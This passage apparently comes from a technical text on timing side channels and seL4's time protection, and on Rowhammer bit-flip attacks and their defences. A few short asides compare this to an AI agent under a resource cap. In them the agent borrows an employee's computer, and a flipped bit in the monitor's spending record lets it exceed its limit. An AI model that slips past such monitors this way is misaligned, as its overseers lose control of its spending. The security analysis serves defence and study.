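| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
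| Level-2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | – | – |

(The 2018 preprint by Ge and colleagues also has a figure for the Arm chip's level-2 cache, which falls from 1,900 to 1.4, equal to its noise limit.)

The Arm figure for branch targets with protection, 62.2, is no evidence of a leak, even though it is higher than the unprotected figure of 7.5, because noise alone could have produced a reading of 73.5 in that test. That noise limit is higher than the largest figure in the protected x86 column, which shows how much the precision of these tests varies.

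That x86 figure, 50.5 millibits for the level-2 cache, is the one clear leak left in the table. If the sender could again send one symbol every 2 milliseconds, it would amount to about 25 bits per second. Ge and colleagues trace most of it to the data prefetcher, a circuit that uses a program's recent memory accesses to predict what data it will need next and fetch it early. The prefetcher has to store information about those accesses, and the kernel had no instruction for clearing it. When they switched the prefetcher off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, against a noise limit of 4.1. This is good evidence, and the published version states the conclusion more firmly than the preprint, which says only that they believe the prefetcher is responsible. They think the rest probably comes from a similar circuit for instructions, which nobody can switch off. Emptying every cache, with the data prefetcher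 off, left no detectable leak, but each switch between programs then took 271 microseconds instead of 30.

Some remedies create new channels. Before a kernel can empty a cache, it has to write any modified data back to memory, which takes longer when there is more of it. On the Arm chip, a sender could transmit 1.4 bits per turn by varying how much modified data it left in the cache. Ge and colleagues made every switch take as long as the slowest one, after which they could no longer distinguish the channel from noise.

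They also measured a channel through interrupts, which seL4's confidentiality theorem had excluded by assuming that every interrupt except the timer's was off. A program could set a device to interrupt during another program's turn, and the interrupt's timing conveyed 0.9 bits. Once the kernel allowed each interrupt only during its owner's turn, 0.5 millibits remained, which was within the noise.

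### Why a clean measurement is not a proof

Cock and colleagues caution that a result below the noise threshold doesn't rule out a channel. A smaller channel could be hidden in the noise. Taking more samples lowers the noise, but this soon becomes impractical. The measurement that found 27 bits per second on the Exynos chip took about 200 hours. They estimated that detecting a channel of 10 bits per second would take 32,000 samples for each symbol, which on the same set-up would mean more than five weeks of continuous observation.

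Even the limits of the best tools leave room for a useful channel. Ge and colleagues regard anything under 1 millibit as negligible. At one symbol every 2 milliseconds, that is up to half a bit per second, enough to leak a 1,024-bit key in about 34 minutes. (For comparison, American defence criteria from the 1980s recommended auditing any channel above a tenth of a bit per second.)

Rare events are also hard to detect. Cock and colleagues give the example of a symbol that has an unusual effect one time in a million. With 10,000 samples per symbol, only about one experiment in a hundred would catch it.

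More samples would not help if the receiver measured the wrong quantity. On the Texas Instruments chip, partitioning the cache appeared to reduce the channel to 5 bits per second, but when Cock and colleagues recorded a different quantity in the same experiment, they found 2,900 bits per second. A variation of a few cycles in the timing of a switch determined whether one part of the receiver stopped at once or ran for an entire extra turn, which made an almost invisible difference very large. The figure of 5 correctly measured what one receiver could learn by one method, but it was not an upper limit on what any receiver could learn.

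Measurement can find problems that a proof of noninterference misses, because test programs run on the whole chip, including parts that nobody has listed, while the proof covers only the hardware in its model. This is how researchers found the inaccurate counter and the leak through the prefetcher. However, a measurement covers only the programs written for the test, while the proof covers every program that could run. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) notes that there was still no proof of freedom from timing channels, so measurement was the only evidence available for timing.

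Tests of an AI agent under a resource cap would have a similar strength and weakness. If the agent has a large effect while every counter stays low, the testers have found an unmodeled resource. If it doesn't, they have learned only about that agent on those tasks, and a more capable agent might use an unmodeled resource that this one didn't.

### Other chips and later measurements

Reading figures from different studies as a trend would be a mistake. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026) checked 83 papers that introduced or improved side-channel attacks for 19 kinds of benchmarking flaw, and found an average of 5.72 per paper. They call comparisons of raw bandwidth between different set-ups "at best meaningless", partly because researchers don't agree on how to count errors. The set-up can also change the leak itself. *Isolation Failure From Shared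 Storage* (2026) reports a timing leak through the store of recently used file data in Linux. The leak's strength depends on the processor, the storage device and the type of virtual machine, and unrelated background activity can increase it.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. In *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016), Ge, Yarom and colleagues tested three Intel and three Arm processors released between 2012 and 2015. They ran the tests on seL4, partly because its proof had already ruled out storage channels, so any channel they found had to be a timing channel. They used every documented means of resetting or disabling the hardware that stores traces of a program's activity. All six processors still had at least one channel that could carry about half a bit per symbol or more.

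On the three Intel chips, the branch-history channel still carried one bit per symbol, its maximum, because Intel provided no way to clear the branch history. On the newest of the three, clearing the store of address translations hardly reduced the channel named after it, presumably because the data cache held copies of the same translations. In response to the Spectre attacks of 2018, Intel added a way to clear the branch predictor. The low x86 figures for branches in the table above depend on that hardware change.

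Commercial chips are hard to investigate further because their manufacturers don't publish the designs. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, instead used an open-source processor core called CVA6, with an experimental version of seL4. CVA6 is much simpler than a recent Intel chip, but it also had serious timing channels. They began by clearing the well-known components, which were the caches, the address translations and the branch predictors. Testing led them to look for others, and they found several deep inside the design, including a small random-number generator that chooses which cache line to replace and a circuit that decides which memory request goes first. They then reset everything in the core that software did not need to keep, instead of relying on a list of components to clear.

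Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, applied the same idea to the OpenC910, a commercial high-performance core whose design is public. They ran it on a programmable test chip and measured leaks through the level-1 data cache, the level-1 instruction cache and the branch history. Without the reset, each leak was several orders of magnitude above the noise limit. With a reset at every switch, all three were below it, and programs ran 1.0% slower on average. The reset is meant to cover all the hidden state in the core, but they measured only these three components and did not study channels outside the core.

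## Can a proof cover hidden hardware state without listing it?

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) argues that a kernel can be proved free of timing channels without a description of everything in the processor that affects speed. Such a description is hard to complete, because manufacturers keep most of the details secret, and even in a simple open design, Wistoff and colleagues found relevant circuits that their first list had left out. The proof only has to assume that the kernel can control all of the processor's microarchitectural state, meaning the contents of caches, predictors and similar hardware that affect speed but not results. It does not have to name the components or give any timings.

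### Divide, reset and wait

The control comes from time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms that Ge and colleagues built and tested on seL4. The kernel divides the hardware it can divide, resets the rest whenever it switches between programs, and makes every switch take the same time.

As before, the kernel divides the large outer caches by choosing which memory each program gets. Engineers call the resulting regions colours. Each group of programs also gets its own copy of the kernel, in memory of that group's colours.

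The caches and predictors inside a processor core are too small to divide among programs without a large loss of speed, and the core mostly looks things up in them by virtual address, which the kernel does not control. But programs on one core take turns using this hardware, so at each switch the kernel can reset it to the same state whatever ran before.

The length of the reset can leak information, because it depends on how much modified data the cache holds. Wistoff and colleagues measured this on the CVA6 core with a sender that varied how many cache lines it modified and a receiver that timed the gap before its own next turn. The receiver learned about 1.3 bits per turn with no defence and about 7.3 of a possible 8 bits with a reset at each switch, so the reset alone made this channel much worse. Once every switch lasted as long as the slowest one, the measurement fell to 1.4 millibits,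 which was below the noise limit.

Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, set out exactly how long the kernel must wait. If the timer is due to end a program's turn at time T₀, the next program starts at

T₀ + w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃.

Each w is a worst-case time. The kernel may still be handling another interrupt when the timer fires, which can delay its response by up to w₀. It then takes up to w₁ to clear the outer caches of data that all copies of the kernel share, up to w₂ to reset the core, and up to w₃ to switch to the next program. The proof assumes these limits, so someone has to establish them for each processor. On one version of CVA6, Wistoff and colleagues measured a worst case of 21,755 cycles from the timer interrupt to the end of the reset, 18,646 of them for writing back and emptying the data cache.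 They set the wait to 22,000 cycles, or 22 microseconds at 1 GHz.

### Time as an unknown function

A model that predicted the speed of each instruction would be hopelessly complicated. The same instruction can take many times longer in one hidden state than in another, and manufacturers do not specify the relationship. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* avoids the problem by leaving the relationship open. The model contains a clock, and each step of a program moves it forward:

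new time = old time + f(m).

Here m is the hidden state on which the speed of that step depends, and f is a function about which the model contains almost no information. A given m might mean 4 cycles or 400. The only requirement is that f is deterministic, so that

if m₁ = m₂, then f(m₁) = f(m₂).

To prove that a step takes equally long in two runs, it is therefore enough to prove that m is the same in both. This turns a question about timing into one about stored values, which the seL4 team already had methods to answer. Noninterference compares what a program can observe in two states of the system. The new version counts the clock and the hidden state that the program can reach as observable.

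The payroll program and the game from the earlier example share a core and must not communicate. Imagine two runs that differ only in the payroll program's work. In one it goes through a large file, and in the other it has almost nothing to do. Three things could differ between the runs when the game's next turn begins.

- **The outer cache.** The game's share holds whatever the game left there, because the payroll program's memory has other colours.
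- **The core.** The kernel has just reset it, so it holds the same fixed values in both runs.
- **The clock.** Suppose the switch needs 18,000 cycles after the large file and 5,000 after the small job. The kernel waits until cycle 22,000 in both runs.

So the game starts from the same state in both runs. If the first instruction is ordinary, its speed depends only on the core and on the game's share of the outer cache. These are the same in both runs, so m is the same, and therefore f(m) is too. The instruction also changes the hidden state in the same way in both runs, so the second instruction starts from matching states, and the argument repeats for the rest of the turn.

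If the game instead makes a system call, the processor runs the game's own copy of the kernel on the game's own data. All copies share a little data, but the kernel accesses it in a way that does not depend on any secrets. Finally, when the timer ends the turn, the kernel again switches at a fixed time. There are no other cases, so the game runs at the same speed in both runs and gets no information about the payroll program. The argument never uses the number of cycles that an instruction takes.

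Suppose the core also contains a prefetcher, which the reset leaves untouched. If the model includes the prefetcher, m can differ between the two runs when the game's turn begins, and the proof fails. If the model omits it because nobody knew about it, the proof succeeds, as with the forgotten register. The game may still run slower on the real chip after the large file.

### A contract with the chip's designers

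Heiser, Klein and Murray state three assumptions behind the argument: the hardware gives the kernel sufficient means to divide and reset hidden state, those means work correctly, and they cover all the hidden state that affects speed. The third is a claim of completeness that the proof does not establish, so it has to come from the processor's supplier.

A hardware–software contract is the stated behaviour of hardware on which software, and proofs about software, may rely. The traditional one is the instruction set architecture, which defines what each instruction does but not how long it takes. The omission is deliberate, because it lets manufacturers redesign a chip for speed without breaking old programs. Time protection needs a stronger contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, a 2023 paper by Buckley, Sison and colleagues, works out its terms in detail. The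 main ones are:

- the kernel can reset everything in the core that affects timing, and can divide the outer caches;
- the reset has a known worst-case time, and how long it takes depends only on the state of the core;
- the time needed to reach an address through an outer cache depends only on addresses that compete for the same space;
- the kernel can wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt.

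Sison and colleagues also assume that programs affect hidden state only through the memory addresses they use. The model would omit a hardware feature that programs could influence in some other way, but could include it if the feature were fully reset at each switch.

The contract can apply to a processor whose components nobody outside the company knows. But saying that it covers "everything" is as strong a claim as a complete list of components would be. The claim is easier to check than such a list, and the chip's designers can do it, whereas kernel developers cannot inspect a secret design. The designers have to go through every element that stores anything, but they only have to determine whether the kernel can divide or reset it, not how it affects speed, which is much harder. Heiser, Klein and Murray admit that depending on the designers leaves them "at the mercy of processor manufacturers".

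A company could describe an AI agent's resource cap in the same way. It could assume that it can meter or block anything the agent might use to have a large effect, instead of listing every resource. The proof would be shorter, but it would assume that the cap is complete rather than prove it. That assumption would be harder to check than one about a chip, because a chip has a finite design that someone can go through, while the agent's surroundings include other people and their computers.

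### Counting too many addresses on purpose

Giving programs memory of different colours restricts the programs but not the kernel, which can access any address. If a system call by the game made the kernel access the payroll program's data, that access would leave a trace in the payroll program's share of the cache. A proof therefore has to show that the kernel, while serving one program, stays within that program's share.

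The proof can't simply follow the kernel's memory accesses one by one, because nobody knows their exact sequence. The specification leaves it out, the compiler can rearrange accesses, and many processors rearrange them again. In its earlier secrecy proof, the seL4 team removed open choices from the specification, but it could not do so here because these choices are part of the hardware's behavior.

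*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* replaces the sequence with a set. The touched-address set contains every address that the kernel might access while it works for a given program. It is too large on purpose: if the kernel reads one field of an object, the set includes the whole object, and if the kernel looks up one entry in a table, the set may include every object in that table. The condition to prove is

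touched addresses ⊆ the running program's share,

where the addresses are physical ones and the kernel's shared data gets separate treatment. The security theorem then allows any sequence of reads, writes and cache-clearing operations that stays inside the set. If the set is {1, 2}, the theorem covers reading 1 and then writing 2, doing the same in reverse, and reading 1 fifty times. It does assume that other programs' secrets have no influence on which of these sequences occurs.

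Including an unnecessary address in the set can make the proof fail, if the address lies outside the program's share, but it cannot make the proof succeed when it should fail. Leaving out a necessary address could, so the model treats any access to an address outside the set as a failure, and the refinement proof has to show that no such failure occurs. A set that is too large is also compatible with refinement, which guarantees only that the code does nothing beyond what the specification allows. Code that touches only some of the permitted addresses is still within the program's share.

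Writing all this down exposed a fault in the original design. Ge and colleagues had tried to bring the kernel's shared data into a known cache state by reading all of it at every switch. Buckley, Sison and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary memory accesses can guarantee a known state without knowledge of the cache's rule for replacing old data, which manufacturers rarely publish. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports supporting experiments by Varun Sethu, who used the same technique on memory shared between programs and found that information still leaked when the shared area was larger than a certain size.

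The team found a simpler remedy for the kernel's own data. They could give each program its own copy of nearly all of it, so that programs shared only a link to the next program on the timetable. The kernel reads that link in the same way at every switch, so reading it leaks no secret.

### Why ordinary chips do not meet the contract

Ge and colleagues tested one x86 and two Arm platforms, and none met the contract. According to Sison, all three lacked a way to clear many elements in the core, and some of those could not be switched off either. The x86 chip had no instruction for emptying only the innermost cache, so the kernel had to empty every level, which is far too slow to do at each switch. No platform had hardware support for waiting until a fixed time, though waiting in software worked well enough in measurements.

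A kernel can try to make up for a missing reset by filling the cache with its own data. When Wistoff and colleagues tried this on CVA6, the leak through the data cache fell only from 1,629 to 1,165 millibits, because the cache chooses at random which line to replace and some of the old data remains. Each switch took about 40,000 cycles.

They then added an instruction, fence.t, that lets the kernel reset the processor core, and built three versions of it. The first cleared only the well-known components, and the data cache still leaked 10.7 millibits, against a noise limit of 1.6. The second also cleared the smaller circuits they had since identified. It closed most of the channels, but a data cache channel kept reappearing in some measurements and carried 248 millibits in one of them.

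The leaks in that case came from the timing of the reset, not from the longer list. The clearing signal reached different parts of the core at slightly different times, so information could pass from a part that still held it into a part that was already clear. A memory request that arrived just before the reset could also stay pending until the reset was over and then leave a trace. A component can therefore leak even if it is on the list and the processor clears it.

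The third version clears everything in the core that software does not need to keep. The designers exempted only the registers that hold programs' data and the processor's settings, and the circuit that controls the clearing. Before clearing, the processor saves its place in the program, writes modified data back to memory and waits for outstanding requests to finish. It then holds the clearing signal for 16 cycles so that the signal reaches everything. This version closed every channel the team measured and took hardly any longer than the other two, because the processor clears most components at the same time.

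Listing what to keep, instead of what to clear, also makes omissions easier to notice. If a designer leaves a circuit off a list of things to clear, it leaks while every program still works. But programs lose their data at the next switch if a register is missing from the list of things to keep, and somebody is likely to notice that quickly.

The slowdown from fence.t depends mainly on the design of the data cache. If the cache delays writing modified data to memory, fence.t adds almost 21,000 cycles to a switch, or about 2.1% of the time on a 1 GHz processor that switches a thousand times a second. If the cache writes every change to memory immediately, the overhead is about 0.3%. The additional circuits increase the core's area by 0.4% according to the paper's results, though its introduction gives 0.13%.

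The outer caches also needed new hardware. Colours divide a cache into a fixed number of equal regions, and a typical Arm board has only 16. Colours are also awkward when a policy allows information to flow in only one direction. Suppose a sensor program may send readings to a logging program, which must not send anything back. If the two share a block of memory, the logging program changes the cache just by reading the block, and the sensor program can detect this by timing its own accesses. Sethu found that the kernel could close this channel by copying the data between separate blocks, with an overhead of roughly 19–34% per page.

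The seL4 team now uses a RISC-V platform with a cache that the kernel can divide into regions of different sizes and clear one region at a time. As of September 2026, they were still adding the fixed waiting time that each clearing operation needs.

Someone must also check that fence.t clears everything. According to the project page for Ge and colleagues' work, PlanV, a company in Munich, will formally verify the circuit, and a RISC-V task group is considering the instruction for the standard. If PlanV succeeds, part of the contract will itself be proved, for a hardware design that anyone can inspect.

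### What was proved by September 2026

Two results are complete, both from 2023. Sison and colleagues proved that a general operating system model prevents timing channels if it uses time protection and the hardware meets the contract. The proof is about 7,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL. The model leaves the system calls unspecified so that other teams can supply their own, and it is not a model of seL4 itself.

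The second result, from Buckley, Sison and colleagues, is a theorem designed for seL4. If a kernel's specification already rules out leaks in the ordinary sense, the kernel touches only addresses in the running program's share, and it carries out each switch correctly, then the specification still rules out leaks after hidden state and a clock are added to it.

Nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets those conditions. The first plan was to add the touched-address set to seL4's specification as an extra variable that would exist only in the proof. Each time the kernel accessed an object, the specification would add the object's address to the set. But many existing proofs depend on certain operations reading data without changing anything. With the new variable, reading also changed the state, because it added an address to the set. Sison counts more than 125 places where this happened. After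 the team had repaired some of the proofs, more than 685 breakages remained in those about the abstract specification alone, plus an unknown number in the proofs about the levels below it.

Liang (2025) explains in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* that the abstract specification does not yet determine how the kernel lays out its objects in memory. More detailed specifications therefore access addresses that the abstract one does not contain. The plan required the set of touched addresses to stay the same or shrink at each more detailed level, but it grew.

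The new plan fixes in advance which addresses belong to each program, and checks at each access that the address belongs to the program now running. Because the plan records nothing and the checks change nothing, the old proofs about reading still hold. The set of addresses is now the program's whole share, which is the largest it can be.

Liang tried the method on the step down to the C code. The proof succeeded for a function that looks up a capability and for one of two uses of a function that updates a capability. It assumed that the corresponding checks in the higher-level specification always pass, that someone supplies a map from addresses to programs, and that a more complicated lookup function behaves correctly. Repairing the proof took about five person-weeks for the first low-level function and about one for the update function, though Liang warns that much of the earlier time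 was spent learning the tools.

As of September 2026, the proof that seL4's abstract specification stays within the fixed set was still in progress, and work on the C code had only begun. There is no theorem yet that seL4 prevents timing channels. When the current work is complete, the theorem will cover a single-core RISC-V version of the kernel whose programs may not communicate at all. Proofs about one-way communication are to follow. The work has been slow partly because the project stopped when a research grant ran out and did not restart until January 2025.

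### What remains outside

Even the finished theorem will not cover every channel on a computer with several cores. All the cores share a connection to memory, and a program on one core can measure how much of its capacity a program on another core is using. Resetting the connection does not help, because the channel works even if the connection stores nothing. Dividing the connection would require guaranteeing each core a share of its capacity, and Heiser, Klein and Murray found no mainstream processor that could enforce such a share exactly. An Intel feature limited each core's share only approximately. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all cores run programs from the same group at any one time. They also leave out hidden state outside the processor chip, such as state in memory controllers.

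Some processors run two programs on one core at the same time, which is called hyperthreading. Both programs use the core's caches and predictors simultaneously, so the kernel cannot reset the caches and predictors between one program and the other. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* concludes that hyperthreading is "fundamentally insecure" and that a kernel should never let programs from different groups share a core this way.

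A program may also leak a secret through how long its own work takes, as OpenSSL did. The kernel can delay each answer, but the system's designer has to choose a time late enough for the slowest case.

Lastly, the theorem excludes power consumption, heat, sound and electromagnetic emissions. The seL4 team does not consider these the kernel's responsibility because an attacker usually has to be near the machine to measure them. However, heat can still affect timing that the model covers. If a processor slows down when it is hot, a program's speed depends on how hard the previous program worked the processor, and resetting the core does not cool it.

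## What happens when memory does not behave as the proof assumes?

The proofs about seL4, including those about time protection, rely on a simple rule: a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. If m(b) is the value at address b, and a program writes v to address a, the new contents m′ are

m′(a) = v, and m′(b) = m(b) for every other address b.

Few proofs state the assumption that reading an address changes nothing, because it comes with the usual description of memory as a table of addresses and values. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, call it an implicit assumption of the formal model. *BliMe* (2022), which describes secure hardware for computing on other people's data, does state it, as a "common and reasonable assumption", and leaves Rowhammer to other defences. The seL4 project concedes in its security policy that Rowhammer may violate the assumption that memory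 is incorruptible, but calls this assumption "quite fundamental to the proofs".

### How one row disturbs another

A computer's main memory is usually DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read or write any capacitor in it. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so a circuit called the memory controller refreshes every row by rewriting its contents, typically once every 64 milliseconds.

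*Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, an undated draft by Berger and Naseredini, explains how this can go wrong. Each activation of a row causes small voltage changes that make cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. One activation does no harm, but very many between two refreshes can drain a nearby cell enough that its bit is misread. The program responsible never wrote to that cell and may have no permission to use it. The effect gets stronger as manufacturers pack cells more closely to make memory cheaper.

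This breaks integrity, because a program has changed data without authorisation. It can also break secrecy, because a flipped bit may cause another program to reveal something or may change a record of who can read what. The RAMBleed attack relies on a memory cell's chance of flipping depending on the data stored around it, so a program can learn about a neighbour's data from flips in its own memory.

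Kim and colleagues, who first described the fault in detail, had built equipment to test how long DRAM holds its data. They knew that reading flash memory could disturb neighbouring cells, and in the summer of 2012 they began to check DRAM for the same problem, as they recall in *Retrospective* (2023). Intel observed such failures in the same year, according to Cojocar and Leong's *Rowhammer* (2026). Kim and colleagues published their results in 2014. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of that paper, reports that the fault appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, which came from three major manufacturers. The oldest affected module dated from 2010, and an ordinary user program was enough to trigger the fault on real computers.

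Seaborn and Dullien (2015) reported that an attacker could defeat a kernel's protection using rowhammer, a hardware fault in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. They found the fault in some of the laptops they tested. On a vulnerable machine, a Linux program with no special privileges could flip bits in the tables that determine which memory each program may use, and so gain the kernel's privileges. The attack exploited the memory hardware, not a mistake in the kernel's code, so a proof that the code was correct would not have ruled it out.

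### More frequent refresh

The quickest response was to refresh memory more often, so that a program would not have time between refreshes to activate a row often enough to cause errors. A reader comment under LWN's *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges* (2015) describes doubling the refresh rate as the only option until better memory controllers arrived, and says it would reduce speed somewhat.

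Doubling the refresh rate is not enough to prevent bit flips caused by repeatedly activating a row of memory. A chip can activate a row about once every 50 nanoseconds, which allows about 1.3 million activations in the usual 64 milliseconds between refreshes and 640,000 in half that time. In *When Mitigations Backfire*, Woo and Saileshwar (2025) report that the fewest activations known to cause a flip fell from 69,200 in 2013 to about 4,800 in 2020. To prevent flips by refreshing alone, a computer would have had to refresh all its memory every few milliseconds in 2013, and more than once a millisecond in 2020. Woo and Saileshwar expect the threshold to keep falling, and mention that even harmless programs could then cause flips by accident.

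### Error correction

Servers and workstations often have memory with error correction, which stores a few extra check bits with each chunk of data. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit in a chunk and detects two. If three bits flip, it may "correct" the wrong one and pass on bad data without warning. Cojocar and Leong of Intel point out that engineers designed error correction for random faults, not for faults an attacker causes on purpose. Researchers have bypassed error correction on two generations of server memory, DDR3 and DDR4.

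Error correction seemed to be enough to stop Rowhammer on graphics cards for about a year. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA card, which produced 16 bit flips per gigabyte. NVIDIA responded with a security notice in July 2025, citing the team's paper and stating that error correction "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). Three further attacks followed, the most effective of which produced 758 flips per gigabyte, and error correction stopped those as well.

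In *GPUThor*, the Toronto team (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate to between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with error correction off. Two flips fell in the same 16-byte chunk in 387 cases, and three flips did in two cases.

The number of chunks with two flips grows with the square of the number of flips. A gigabyte has about 67 million such chunks, so 16 flips scattered at random would almost never share one. On the worst card, the RTX A5000, Lin and colleagues found about 94,000 flips in the quarter of a gigabyte they tested. Random scatter would put two in the same chunk about 265 times, and they found 306. So the flips hardly clustered, but error correction also depends on flips being rare, and on this card they were not.

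With error correction switched on, a day-long test of one section of an RTX A6000's memory produced 11 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect, according to The Hacker News. The paper's introduction gives a higher average for detected errors, about one an hour. Each detected error shut the card down until someone reset it, but the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds first, and programs could use the corrupted data in that time. Lin and colleagues gained full control of the computer with error correction on. NVIDIA's notice was right about the 2025 attack, but error correction did not stop this stronger one.

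### Tracking busy rows

After Project Zero's report, memory manufacturers added logic to their chips meant to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. They kept the designs secret. Google (2021) recalls that Rowhammer seemed to have faded away once DDR4 memory with these defences became common.

The trackers could follow only a few rows at a time, which is enough if only a few are busy. In 2020 the paper *TRRespass* showed that a program could spread its activity over more rows than the chip could follow. The designs also depended on which rows a busy row could disturb. Researchers had thought that bits flipped only in the two adjacent rows, but in 2021 Google's Half-Double work found weaker effects further away. TechRadar's *Modern memory chips increasingly vulnerable to this physical hacking technique* adds that the technique had not worked on older chips, where the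 rows were further apart. The assumption about adjacent rows may well have been true when researchers first made it.

Some processors do the tracking instead of the memory chip, so they have to know which rows are physically adjacent. According to Cojocar and Leong, they may not know this because manufacturers lay out rows in a different order from their addresses and replace defective rows with spares elsewhere on the chip. A processor can then refresh the row with the neighbouring address while leaving the physically adjacent row unprotected. Intel studies the layout of particular memory chips to reduce such mistakes.

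DDR5, the next generation, at first looked much more resistant. *TFL* (2026) recounts that the first successful attack, ZenHammer, worked on only one of ten modules. Later analyses found that more frequent refresh and undocumented defences had made the fault harder to trigger, though the cells were no sturdier. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how those defences behaved and caused flips on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested. They gained full control of an ordinary computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. All 15 modules came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, but SecurityWeek reports that the researchers warned against assuming other makes are safe.

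The immediate remedy was again to refresh memory more often. Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix but slowed the test machine by 8.4%. In October 2026, Antipov reported in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense") that AMD had made a more protective refresh mode the default for many of its desktop processors. That mode uses a different mechanism, so the 8.4% figure does not apply to it. PC Games Hardware, the website Antipov cites for the change, published no measurements of its own of the slowdown. Memory that users had tuned for speed could become unstable under the new setting.

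### Counting every row

Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* argues that tracking and error correction only make a successful attack less likely, and that anyone who understands the tracking can get round it. Google helped to define an alternative, per-row activation counting, in which the chip keeps a counter for every row, so it counts a row's activations however many other rows are in use. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip signals the memory controller to pause while it refreshes the neighbouring rows.

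The DDR5 standard now includes counting row activations as an option, but Google wrote after Phoenix that current DDR5 systems did not support it, so most of the evidence about it comes from analysis and simulation. The standard leaves details such as how to queue rows due for attention to manufacturers, and Woo and Saileshwar cite studies that found weaknesses in designs that use a simple queue.

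Activations may also be the wrong thing to count. Holding a row open for a long time disturbs its neighbours too, an effect called RowPress, and an activation count does not measure how long each activation lasted. Mutlu (2026), in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, found that existing physical models of both effects disagreed with measurements on real chips about basic matters such as how many bits flip and how many activations it takes. Mutlu's simulations match the measurements better. Until such models are reliable, a safe limit for the counters has to come largely from testing samples of chips.

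### A defence that opened a timing channel

Even if counting how often each row is used prevents every bit flip, it can leak information. When a counter reaches its limit, the memory controller typically delays all requests to that part of memory for 350 nanoseconds. Other programs, including those on other processor cores, can tell from the delay that some program has been using a row heavily. If two programs have data in the same row, they share its counter, and one can infer how many times the other has used the row.

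In a simulator, Woo and Saileshwar measured two cooperating programs sending 11,000 to 41,000 bits per second through the pauses alone, and 39,000 to 124,000 when they shared a row. The same channel revealed bits of a secret key in fewer than 200 encryptions, from a version of AES already known to be vulnerable to such leaks. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports similar channels in two Rowhammer defences and shows that an observer could use one to recognise which website someone had opened.

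Most timing channels come from features that save time, such as caches, and an owner who accepts a slower machine can switch many of those features off. But switching off the counters would bring Rowhammer back, so Woo and Saileshwar propose instead that the memory controller pause at fixed intervals, whatever the programs are doing, and often enough that no counter reaches its limit. In their simulations, this slowed programs by 3.4% on memory that needs 1,024 activations to produce a flip. For memory in which 128 are enough, *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* concludes that closing the channel completely reduces performance substantially.

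The remedy resembles the fixed wait in time protection. But the counters are in the memory chips, outside the processor, where the kernel's reset does not reach them. Adding the counters so that memory obeys the rule about stored values may therefore break an assumption in a timing proof.

### A missing clock and a false rule

Timing channels and Rowhammer affect a theorem in different ways. Suppose the theorem has the form

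if assumptions A hold, then the system has property P.

If the model has no clock, A can still be true of everything in the model, and then P is true as well. But P, like seL4's confidentiality theorem, does not cover timing. Khakpour and colleagues proved that one program on an ARMv7 processor cannot leak information to another, and Murray and van Oorschot find the same limit in that proof.

If memory cells can change without a write, A is false, and the theorem gives no reason to believe any part of P. A timing leak in seL4 leaves the kernel's correctness and integrity theorems just as useful, but a flipped bit in the kernel's memory could break its correctness, integrity and confidentiality together. Murray and van Oorschot stress that even this would not refute the proof, though it would matter greatly to anyone relying on the real system.

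Rowhammer differs from a timing channel, although the models leave out electrical charge just as they leave out time. DRAM stores values as charge, so a model that ignores how charge leaks can be wrong about the values it describes. A model without time can still be right about them, because how long a calculation takes does not normally change its result.

The same distinction applies to an agent's resource cap. When the agent comparing suppliers borrows an employee's computer, the cap is incomplete, but the agent has still spent less than 50 dollars. Suppose instead that it has spent 49 dollars, which the monitor stores in binary as 110001, and that the first digit flips to 0. The record now reads 17. The monitor correctly compares 17 with 50 and lets the agent spend another 33 dollars, for a total of 82. The agent would exceed its limit even if the list of resources were complete, because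 the proof of compliance assumed that the record changes only when the monitor updates it.

### Verified kernels and faulty memory

No one appears to have published a test of Rowhammer against seL4 or any other verified kernel. Project Zero and the Phoenix team demonstrated their attacks on Linux. seL4 also keeps its tables in ordinary memory, and its proofs would not stop a bit there from flipping, but nobody has shown how easily a program could exploit such a flip. The seL4 Foundation says the proof's predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray changes memory at random. A program that can cause flips is more dangerous than a cosmic ray because it can keep trying until a useful bit changes.

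The danger outside the laboratory is hard to judge. Antipov reports no confirmed use of Rowhammer in a real attack, and Heckel and Weissteiner (2025) list six weaknesses in the research on it, including small samples, unrealistic scenarios and results that cannot be compared. Estimates of how often attacks would succeed therefore call for caution, but a single reproducible bit flip is enough to contradict the rule about memory.

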